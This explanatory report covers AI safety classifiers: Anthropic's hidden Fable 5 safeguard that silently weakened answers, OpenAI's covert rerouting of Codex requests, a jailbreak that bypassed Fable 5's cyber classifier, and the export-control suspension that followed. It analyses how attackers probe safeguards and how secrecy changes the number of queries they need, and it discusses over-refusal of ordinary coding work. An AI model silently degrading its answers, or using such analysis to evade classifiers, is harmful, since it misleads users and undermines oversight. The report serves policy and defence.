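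- Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared that the safeguard would hold back people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

Some of these objections concern the restriction and others the secrecy. Howard's complaint would apply equally to an open refusal. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the visible cybersecurity and biology filters could be frustrating but that Anthropic was within its rights to use them. He saw the hidden safeguard as the damaging part. Zvi Mowshowitz took a similar view in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepting that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from using the model for frontier development but calling its initial approach a serious mistake.

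Neyshabur's worry shows why the secrecy mattered even to people the safeguard wasn't meant to target. Anthropic said the safeguard was narrow and would not affect the vast majority of AI work. But a cancer researcher who got a poor answer about training a model could not check whether the safeguard was the cause.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days of the launch. It apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they did for cybersecurity and biology. API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. On 11 June, Anthropic replaced the description in the system card and recorded the change in its changelog. It kept the restriction itself and later applied a classifier for frontier development to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using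 Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the new visibility but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusal.

Anthropic also explained why it had chosen secrecy, in a statement that Willison reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. It said a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. The company thought it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. It warned that the visible version would be easier to work around, so keeping it robust would mean more false positives while the company improved its classifiers, but it didn't estimate how many more.

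### OpenAI's rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI had a milder version of the problem four months earlier. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first that the company treated as High capability for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no percentage.

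OpenAI published the policy, but it began rerouting requests before most of its products displayed notices to users. In *Ask HN* (2026), a customer reported that on 12 February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, which he had been using since the morning, became slower and felt different. He turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. At one point, only an early test version of OpenAI's command-line tool displayed a notice, and OpenAI promised notices in its other products within days. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent developer's guide, both the command-line tool and the app displayed rerouting notices by the end of April, and the API's logs recorded which model had answered.

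Some of OpenAI's checks applied to whole accounts, which made an unnoticed switch much worse for a test. Vaughan explains that repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests, including harmless ones. If that happened after question 100 of a 1,000-question test, the older model would answer the remaining 900. OpenAI planned to replace account-level checks with request-level ones in most cases.

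The table compares what customers could find out in each case.

| Customer's question | Fable 5, hidden safeguard | Fable 5, after the change | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mechanism exist? | Yes, according to the system card | Yes, according to the system card | Yes, according to OpenAI's documentation |
| Did it act on my request? | No way to tell | Notice in the app, reason in the API | Visible in logs; notices came later |
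| Which model answered? | Fable 5, deliberately weakened | Recorded when a fallback occurs | Named in the logs |
| How do I contest it? | No flagged request to point to | Feedback button or appeal form | Feedback command or identity check |

### Logs and appeals

A customer needs good records to make a strong appeal. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that a notice about an extra check doesn't by itself mean that OpenAI has found a breach of its rules. If OpenAI repeatedly blocks a harmless request, it asks the customer to send the exact message, the model, the time and time zone, the request's identification number if there is one, and a short description with sensitive details removed. An insurer should therefore log these details automatically, along with the model that actually answered, because the model name in its own settings may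 be an alias, a general name that can point to a different model later.

Feedback buttons help a company improve its classifier, but they don't necessarily restore the customer's service. A thumbs-down in ChatGPT, for example, doesn't immediately lift an account-level check. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that customers can temporarily lose access to the company's most capable cybersecurity models and should contact support if they need it back before a seven-day period ends. An insurer that could lose its claims assistant for a week needs a second model ready.

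Exemptions can help people whose normal work looks suspicious. On 5 February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot for defensive security work, which individuals could join by verifying their identity. This is a sensible way to reduce false positives among known professionals, but it leaves out people who have no reason to expect to be flagged. Vaughan describes a user whom the classifier flagged for routine work on a program's interface. The *Ask HN* thread includes a complaint that the rerouting returned even after verification.

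### Does secrecy make a safeguard stronger?

Anthropic's argument about probing is sound but limited. Suppose an attacker can disguise a request to any degree from 1 to 100, and wants the weakest disguise that works because heavier ones spoil the answer. If every block is visible, the attacker can try 50, then 25 or 75, and keep halving the range, finding the boundary in at most seven requests.

With hidden weakening, the attacker has to judge from the quality of the answers. Say Fable solves 80% of the attacker's test problems normally and 60% when weakened. By the formula used for canary releases, distinguishing the two takes

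7.84 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 78 problems

at each level of disguise. Seven levels and a set of undisguised, unrestricted problems for comparison come to about 620 graded answers instead of seven requests. That would be a real nuisance for a casual attacker. But the safeguard was aimed at organisations that build frontier models, which spend heavily on computing and test models for a living, and they could easily grade 620 answers. A doctoral student who wondered why her code kept failing probably couldn't. Secrecy would therefore have given the least protection against the people Anthropic most wanted to stop.

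Anthropic's claim that the hidden safeguard would produce very few false positives is harder to assess. Users can't complain about a weakening they don't know about, so the company would have had to find nearly all the mistakes itself.

A hidden false positive also does more harm than a visible one. Someone who sees a fallback notice can rephrase the question or use another model, but someone who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build it into a product or spend days looking for the fault. Even if visibility made false positives ten times as common, it would still be the better choice whenever a hidden one did more than ten times as much harm. This is easily the case when a hidden one wastes a day of an engineer's time and a visible one causes a moment's annoyance.

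A company can more easily defend keeping secret how a mechanism detects misuse than what it does to an answer. Customers can still measure how often the mechanism blocks their requests even if the company withholds its thresholds and the length of its monitoring window. But if the mechanism silently changes an answer, it makes their measurements wrong, along with any decisions based on them.

### Between secrecy and full notice

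A provider could tell the account holder, but not the person typing, that a mechanism had acted on a request. The insurer's security team would learn that a classifier had acted on an employee's request, but a thief using that employee's login would not. This works well when the danger comes from one user inside an honest organisation. OpenAI already lets businesses attach an identifier to each user, so that after human review and warnings it can cut off one person instead of the whole organisation. The approach would have been little help with the hidden Fable safeguard, because the account holder was often the suspect.

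The provider could also delay notice, for example by sending a list of affected requests after 30 days. The delay would protect less than it seems to, because an attacker could try all 100 levels of disguise on the first day and learn every result a month later. Only an attacker who tried one disguise at a time would need seven months to find the boundary. The list would let the insurer correct a test before signing a long contract, but it would arrive too late for staff who had already acted on a weakened answer.

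The provider could also report only a total, such as "we altered 3% of your answers last month". An attacker who mixes many wordings together would learn much less from this, and the customer could still calculate the largest error it might cause in its own tests. If the provider altered 3% of the test answers, the score can change by at most three percentage points. The insurer could then trust a ten-point difference between two models but not a two-point one. The provider would have to report the total for the test itself, because a monthly average could hide a much higher rate on those questions.

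Finally, an independent auditor could check a hidden mechanism on customers' behalf. If the auditor examined 300 randomly chosen weakened answers and found that every request concerned frontier development, the 3/n rule would support a claim that fewer than 1% of the interventions were mistakes. But the auditor would need to read the requests, which Anthropic's current terms for outside evaluators don't allow. To avoid reading customers' requests, an auditor could send its own questions from ordinary-looking accounts and compare the answers with those of an unrestricted copy of the model. Either audit would show how often the mechanism goes wrong overall, but an insurer would still not know which of the answers it had received to discard.

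## Detecting failure and withdrawing or replacing the mechanism

Customers' complaints reveal false positives but hardly any misses, so after release a company has to watch several signals.

### Signals to watch

| Signal | Failure it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block and fallback rates by customer and task | Too many blocks for one kind of work, or a mechanism that has stopped | Doesn't separate right blocks from wrong ones |
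| Appeals | Harmless requests that the mechanism keeps blocking | Many people give up without appealing |
| Reviewed sample of blocked requests | Falling precision | Reviewers need access to customers' text |
| Reviewed sample of unflagged requests | Common kinds of miss | Almost never finds rare ones |
| Known attacks sent through every route | A mechanism that is off or broken | Covers only known attacks |
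| Outside reports | New bypasses | Outsiders need somewhere to send them |

A serious fault affecting one customer can barely change the platform's overall block rate. Suppose the insurer sends 20,000 of the platform's 10 million daily requests, and an update makes the filter block a quarter of the insurer's requests instead of 0.5%. The insurer's blocked requests rise from 100 a day to 5,000, but the platform's overall block rate rises only from 0.50% to 0.55%.

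Fable 5's fallbacks were also concentrated in certain kinds of work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 and 22.0% overall. These figures imply that about 15% of the tasks went to Opus, whereas Anthropic reports fallbacks in under 5% of sessions in ordinary traffic.

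A sudden lack of blocks is also a warning sign. If a filter normally blocks 0.05% of requests, the insurer should see about ten blocks a day, and the chance of a day with none is about 1 in 22,000 if the blocks are independent. A customer with 1,000 requests a day would need six days without a block before it had reason to suspect a fault. It could detect one sooner by sending a known test attack every hour, with the platform's permission. With hourly tests, Anthropic would have learned within an hour that its biology classifiers were off on the contractor platforms.

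### Why misses come to light through outsiders

In the running example, the classifier misses five harmful requests a day among 10 million. Staff who read 1,000 random unflagged requests a day would find one about every five and a half years. They can improve their odds by reading requests that scored just below the threshold, but a good bypass makes a harmful request look ordinary, so its score may be far below it.

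The remaining way to learn of failures is from people who look for bypasses and are willing to report them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the two governments' testers found a range of weaknesses in the company's classifiers, some after deployment. Customers, academics and rival companies find others.

A company can also use outside reports to measure how well its monitoring works, which is one of the aims listed in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. If researchers report 20 bypasses and the monitoring had already flagged five of them, it detects about a quarter of the bypasses that researchers use. It probably detects a smaller share of those criminals use, since criminals try harder to hide.

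Companies often make it difficult to report a bypass. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that offered a concrete way to do so. To report a bypass involving biological or chemical weapons, a researcher had to be accepted into a programme, sign a confidentiality agreement and accept a grading scheme that the company kept private. Google relied on feedback buttons in its products, which sent no acknowledgement. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, about a universal bypass that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

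Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity bypasses of Fable 5 lets anyone submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why the company is more open about cybersecurity than about biology, where the potential harm is at least as great.

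Gleave and another AI safety researcher propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports of flaws, grade them and give developers a limited time to fix the problem before publication. CERT/CC, a US coordination centre, has done this for ordinary software flaws since 1988. Both researchers have a professional interest in better access because of their field, and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers. Their proposal is still sound, because a company that receives a report has an incentive to play it down, and the person who sent it currently has nowhere to appeal.

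### Choosing a response

| Response | Best suited to | Safe when |
|---|---|---|
| Retune: move the threshold | Too many blocks, or misses that score close to the threshold | The company has measured both error rates at the new threshold |
| Retrain: teach the classifier new examples | A new kind of attack or a recurring false positive | The old version or another layer gives enough protection meanwhile |
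| Roll back: restore the previous version | A bad update | Attackers have no known bypass for the previous version |
| Switch off the mechanism | A filter that causes outages or corrupts answers | Other layers can handle the harmful requests it was stopping |
| Withdraw the model | A serious bypass with no quick fix | Customers have another way to do essential work |

Lowering the threshold is fast but catches only some missed requests. If a disguise lowers a harmful request's score from 70 to 35, moving the threshold from 40 to 30 will catch it. If the score falls to 5, catching it would require a threshold so low that the classifier would also block much of the platform's ordinary work.

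When a training change makes a model worse, as happened with GPT-4o, the obvious response is to roll it back. Rolling back can be the wrong response when attackers bypass a classifier, because the previous version may have the same weakness or an older one that attackers already know about. A company can also combine responses, such as temporarily blocking a whole subject while it retrains the classifier.

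Switching off a faulty safeguard may do more harm than leaving it on. Suppose someone publishes a way to bypass a platform's safety classifier, and 60 of the platform's 100 daily harmful requests use it. The classifier still blocks 38 of the other 40 (95%). With the classifier off, all 100 get through, and the number will probably grow as attackers notice.

The decision whether to switch off a faulty classifier is closer when the fault is false positives. If a bad update raises wrong blocks from 50,000 to 500,000 a day, and each costs the user 20 cents, the classifier does $100,000 of harm a day. If it still stops 95 harmful requests a day, and each would have done $1,000 of harm, it prevents $95,000 of harm, so switching it off is slightly better. If each would have done $1 million of harm, it prevents $95 million, and the company should keep it on while it repairs the fault or restores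 the previous version.

Withdrawing the model makes sense if the bypass does more harm than the model does good while the company prepares a fix. In the earlier invented example, access to the model was worth $500,000 a day. One additional successful attack every two days, each causing $1 million of harm, would cancel that benefit. As before, this counts only harm that attackers couldn't have done with other tools. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed on this point.

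### The suspension and return of Fable 5

- **9 June:** Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners.
- **Within days:** US officials learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and obtained several software vulnerabilities and one exploit. Steptoe, a law firm, cites an Axios report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials.
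- **12 June:** At 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from both models, including its own employees. The order took effect at once and Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, including customers of the cloud platforms.
- **26 June:** The government allowed Mythos 5 to return for some US organisations.
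- **30 June:** The government lifted the controls, and Anthropic announced a retrained classifier.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own products. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, access through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry followed soon after.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the Commerce Department issued the order when Anthropic did not immediately fix the bypass and disable the model. Anthropic gave a different account on the day of the order, saying that it had received only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

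Anthropic later tested other models on the material in Amazon's report and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's least capable current models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which the classifier had been blocking as part of its safety margin.

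That conclusion fits the vulnerability-finding better than the exploit. Anthropic's list of what the classifier should stop, published in early July, includes exploit development, which the company calls high-risk even though security professionals also do it. By that standard the classifier missed something it should have caught, though the miss may have given an attacker very little. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the attacker would have gained little, but it comes from the company whose product was under suspension.

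### What 18 days of testing could cover

Anthropic announced the new classifier 18 days after the order. Training probably took only a small part of that time, since Sangfor can retrain and test its classifier within a day. It was harder to show that the new version was better and did not interfere with ordinary work.

The evidence for the original safeguards had taken longer to collect. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reported that a private reward programme had received 2,000 submissions without a successful bypass. An outside partner tried 30 publicly known techniques on the final launch version, and the model refused every single-message request for help with a cyberattack. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, got past the safeguards, which Anthropic had attached to Opus 4.8 for the test. Over five days of repeated attempts with custom software, Trajectory Labs used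 the model to exploit a flaw in Firefox.

Anthropic could have replayed many of those attacks against the new classifier within hours. New expert testing would have taken longer, but it was possible on a modest scale. The production system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* underwent 1,736 hours of human testing. If the classifier were ready on the first day, twelve people working eight hours a day could do that much testing in 18 days. If it took ten days to build, 27 people could do it in the remaining eight. Anthropic did not publish the number of expert testing hours when it announced the new version.

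The suspension also removed the best source of evidence on false positives. Fable 5 had no public traffic, so Anthropic couldn't run the new classifier in shadow mode on Fable customers' requests or try it on a small share of them. It could have used stored requests from the three days after launch, or live traffic to Opus 4.8. Either would have given a reasonable estimate of the overall block rate, but three days of requests from people trying out a new model were a poor sample of their later work.

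Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance of at least one success would be about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. Real attempts aren't independent, and monitoring may catch a person who keeps trying. Even so, a high block rate per attempt is less reassuring when attackers can easily make many attempts.

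The government testers' view is even harder to interpret. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards, and their praise applies equally to the version Amazon bypassed and its replacement. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* treats the 99% figure as independently verified, but in its announcement Anthropic claims only that the testers shared its general assessment.

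### Lower scores after the return

Anthropic gave no rate for the extra false positives that it expected in routine coding. BridgeMind, a group that runs coding benchmarks, said Fable 5's score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 for debugging and from 73.6 to 38.4 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), according to IBTimes UK's *Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid*. Nobody had independently verified these scores.

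BridgeMind blamed frequent fallbacks to Opus 4.8. If fallbacks were the only cause, Opus would have to score 25.9 or less on debugging, because the result could not fall below Opus's own score even if Opus handled every task. The gap between the two models would then be far larger than on Agents' Last Exam, where Opus scored 15.8% and Fable scored 22.8% on the tasks it answered itself.

More likely, the benchmark counted some blocked tasks as failures. If every blocked task scored zero and the rest were equally difficult, the classifier would have blocked about 70% of the debugging tasks and 48% of the refactoring tasks. In tests described in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, counting refusals as wrong answers lowered Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%.

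BridgeMind's results are therefore a reason to investigate, but weak evidence about how much the classifier disrupted ordinary programming. A customer could settle the question for its own work by rerunning saved tasks and recording whether Fable answered each one, whether Opus did, and whether the request failed.

### The order and the limits of government power

The order provides little evidence about the quality of the original classifier. It confirmed that a bypass existed, but Anthropic had already said it expected people to find some. CNAS notes that Anthropic's launch documents reported a bypass found by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute developed it for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

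The decision to lift the order is also weak evidence that the new classifier works, because the government wanted more than a technical fix. In his 26 June letter on the partial return of Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the negotiations and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on security assessments.

The case is much better evidence about government power. CNAS describes it as the first use of export-control authority to restrict an AI model. Steptoe explains why a rule about nationality could shut the model down worldwide. Under US export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology counts as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic would have needed licences covering all its foreign users and a way to identify them.

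Restricting access by nationality was a poor response to the bypass. American criminals could use the bypass as easily as foreign ones, and foreign security teams lost a tool they used for defence. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had access with fewer safeguards, so a bypass of Fable's classifier gave them nothing new.

Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, supported the administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning". Security experts led by Alex Stamos asked the government to lift the controls, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders when no real risk justified it. Officials may have had evidence they couldn't publish, but outsiders could not judge whether the response was proportionate.

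CNAS recommends a standing process in which government experts would reproduce a reported bypass, test it on other developers' models and match the response to the risk. Responses would range from a patch to wider repairs, identity checks and, for the most serious risks, cutting off public access. This process would have suited the Fable case well, because the central disagreement was whether other models could do the same thing, and a few days of testing could have resolved much of it. The government would still need an emergency power to suspend access when a bypass gives attackers new capabilities, but it could limit the suspension to a fixed period and state what the developer must do to end it.

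### A severity scale for bypasses

In early July, Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, proposed a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a bypass on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
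| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The model produces expert-level work with potentially severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works across many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work and remains confidential | Is already public |

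The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total to a level. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass is CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. For example, they might raise it if a narrow technique exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software.

The Amazon bypass's rating depends heavily on the first axis, capability gain. If Anthropic is right that widely available models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit, the gain is zero and the bypass is CJS-0. In that case, the government took Fable 5 offline over a finding in the lowest category. But Anthropic reported only whether the other models could do the work. If Fable did it much faster or more reliably, an assessor could score the capability gain higher, and the other three axes would then affect the rating.

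Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of Java software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw before then would have been valuable to an attacker, but one that lets a model find it today is rated CJS-0 because every scanner already detects it. At the other end of the scale, Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives the example of a publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards across many offensive tasks, which is rated CJS-4.

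This moving baseline makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but as developers release more capable models, more dangerous abilities become "widely available", and bypasses that expose them receive lower scores. Ransomware that locks a hospital's computers does the same harm however many models could have helped the attacker. A government that cares about total harm would therefore need to track the baseline as well as the scores.

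Resilient Cyber objects that the scale doesn't account for where the model is running. A bypass that is only a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot could be an emergency in an agent that can change a company's live systems. It cites the experience with CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale for software flaws that Anthropic used as a model for its proposal. Organisations relied on CVSS scores to decide what to repair first, although the scores didn't show whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system was exposed. The US government has since replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS with a method that considers such facts.

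Resilient Cyber also doubts that developers should control the scale used to judge their own products. It would prefer that an industry body control it, such as OWASP, which publishes security guidance and is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber's author helped found that scoring project, so the recommendation isn't disinterested, but developers do have a conflict of interest. In the Amazon case, Anthropic would have been scoring a bypass while its main product was offline because of it.

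The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since published its own version. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Tom's Hardware) describes four similar components, each scored from 0 to 3. Two measure severity and two measure likelihood, and together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain now sets a maximum rating as well as a minimum, so a public, easy bypass can't receive a top rating if it gives attackers little. Developers should still address a bypass that scores zero, but through their usual procedures.

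In the forum's version, more developers support a single scale, which should make ratings easier to compare. It doesn't settle who should rate the models, since the forum belongs to the companies whose models would be rated. The group asked for comments by 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

### What customers can do

Steptoe advises customers not to let critical work depend on a single model. The right backup depends on what has failed. The insurer could use Fable 5 on Google Cloud during an AWS outage, but that would not have helped in June 2026, when the model became unavailable on every platform. Opus 4.8 would have worked then, because Anthropic's other models stayed online. A model from another developer would also work if an order or fault affected all of Anthropic's products.

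The insurer should prepare the backup while the main model is still working:

1. Sign the contract, complete the privacy review and set up access for the second model.
2. Put the insurer's own filters in front of both models, since the backup may lack the safeguards of the first.
3. Save about 300 typical claims questions with correct answers and run them on both models every month.
4. Send 2% of live conversations to the backup all year, so that an expired login or a changed response format comes to light before an emergency.
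5. Write down who may order the switch and which work comes first.

The insurer also needs to check the backup's capacity. If the insurer has 20,000 conversations a day but the backup account allows only 5,000, three quarters of the work will stop. The insurer can reserve more capacity or decide in advance which work comes first, such as storm and injury claims before routine letters. It shouldn't expect to buy extra capacity on the day it switches, when thousands of other customers may be trying to do the same.

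Pinning a model version keeps the insurer's test results valid, but it can't keep a withdrawn model online, and it may not cover the developer's classifier. Fable 5 came back under the same name with a new classifier, and customers could not keep the old one.

The insurer should therefore treat a model's return as a new release. Before moving its claims work back to Fable 5 in July, it could have run its 300 saved questions and compared the blocks, fallbacks and correct answers with its June results. If the new classifier had blocked none, the 3/n rule would have supported a block rate below 1% for similar questions. If it had blocked 30, the insurer could have left the work on the backup and sent Anthropic those examples.
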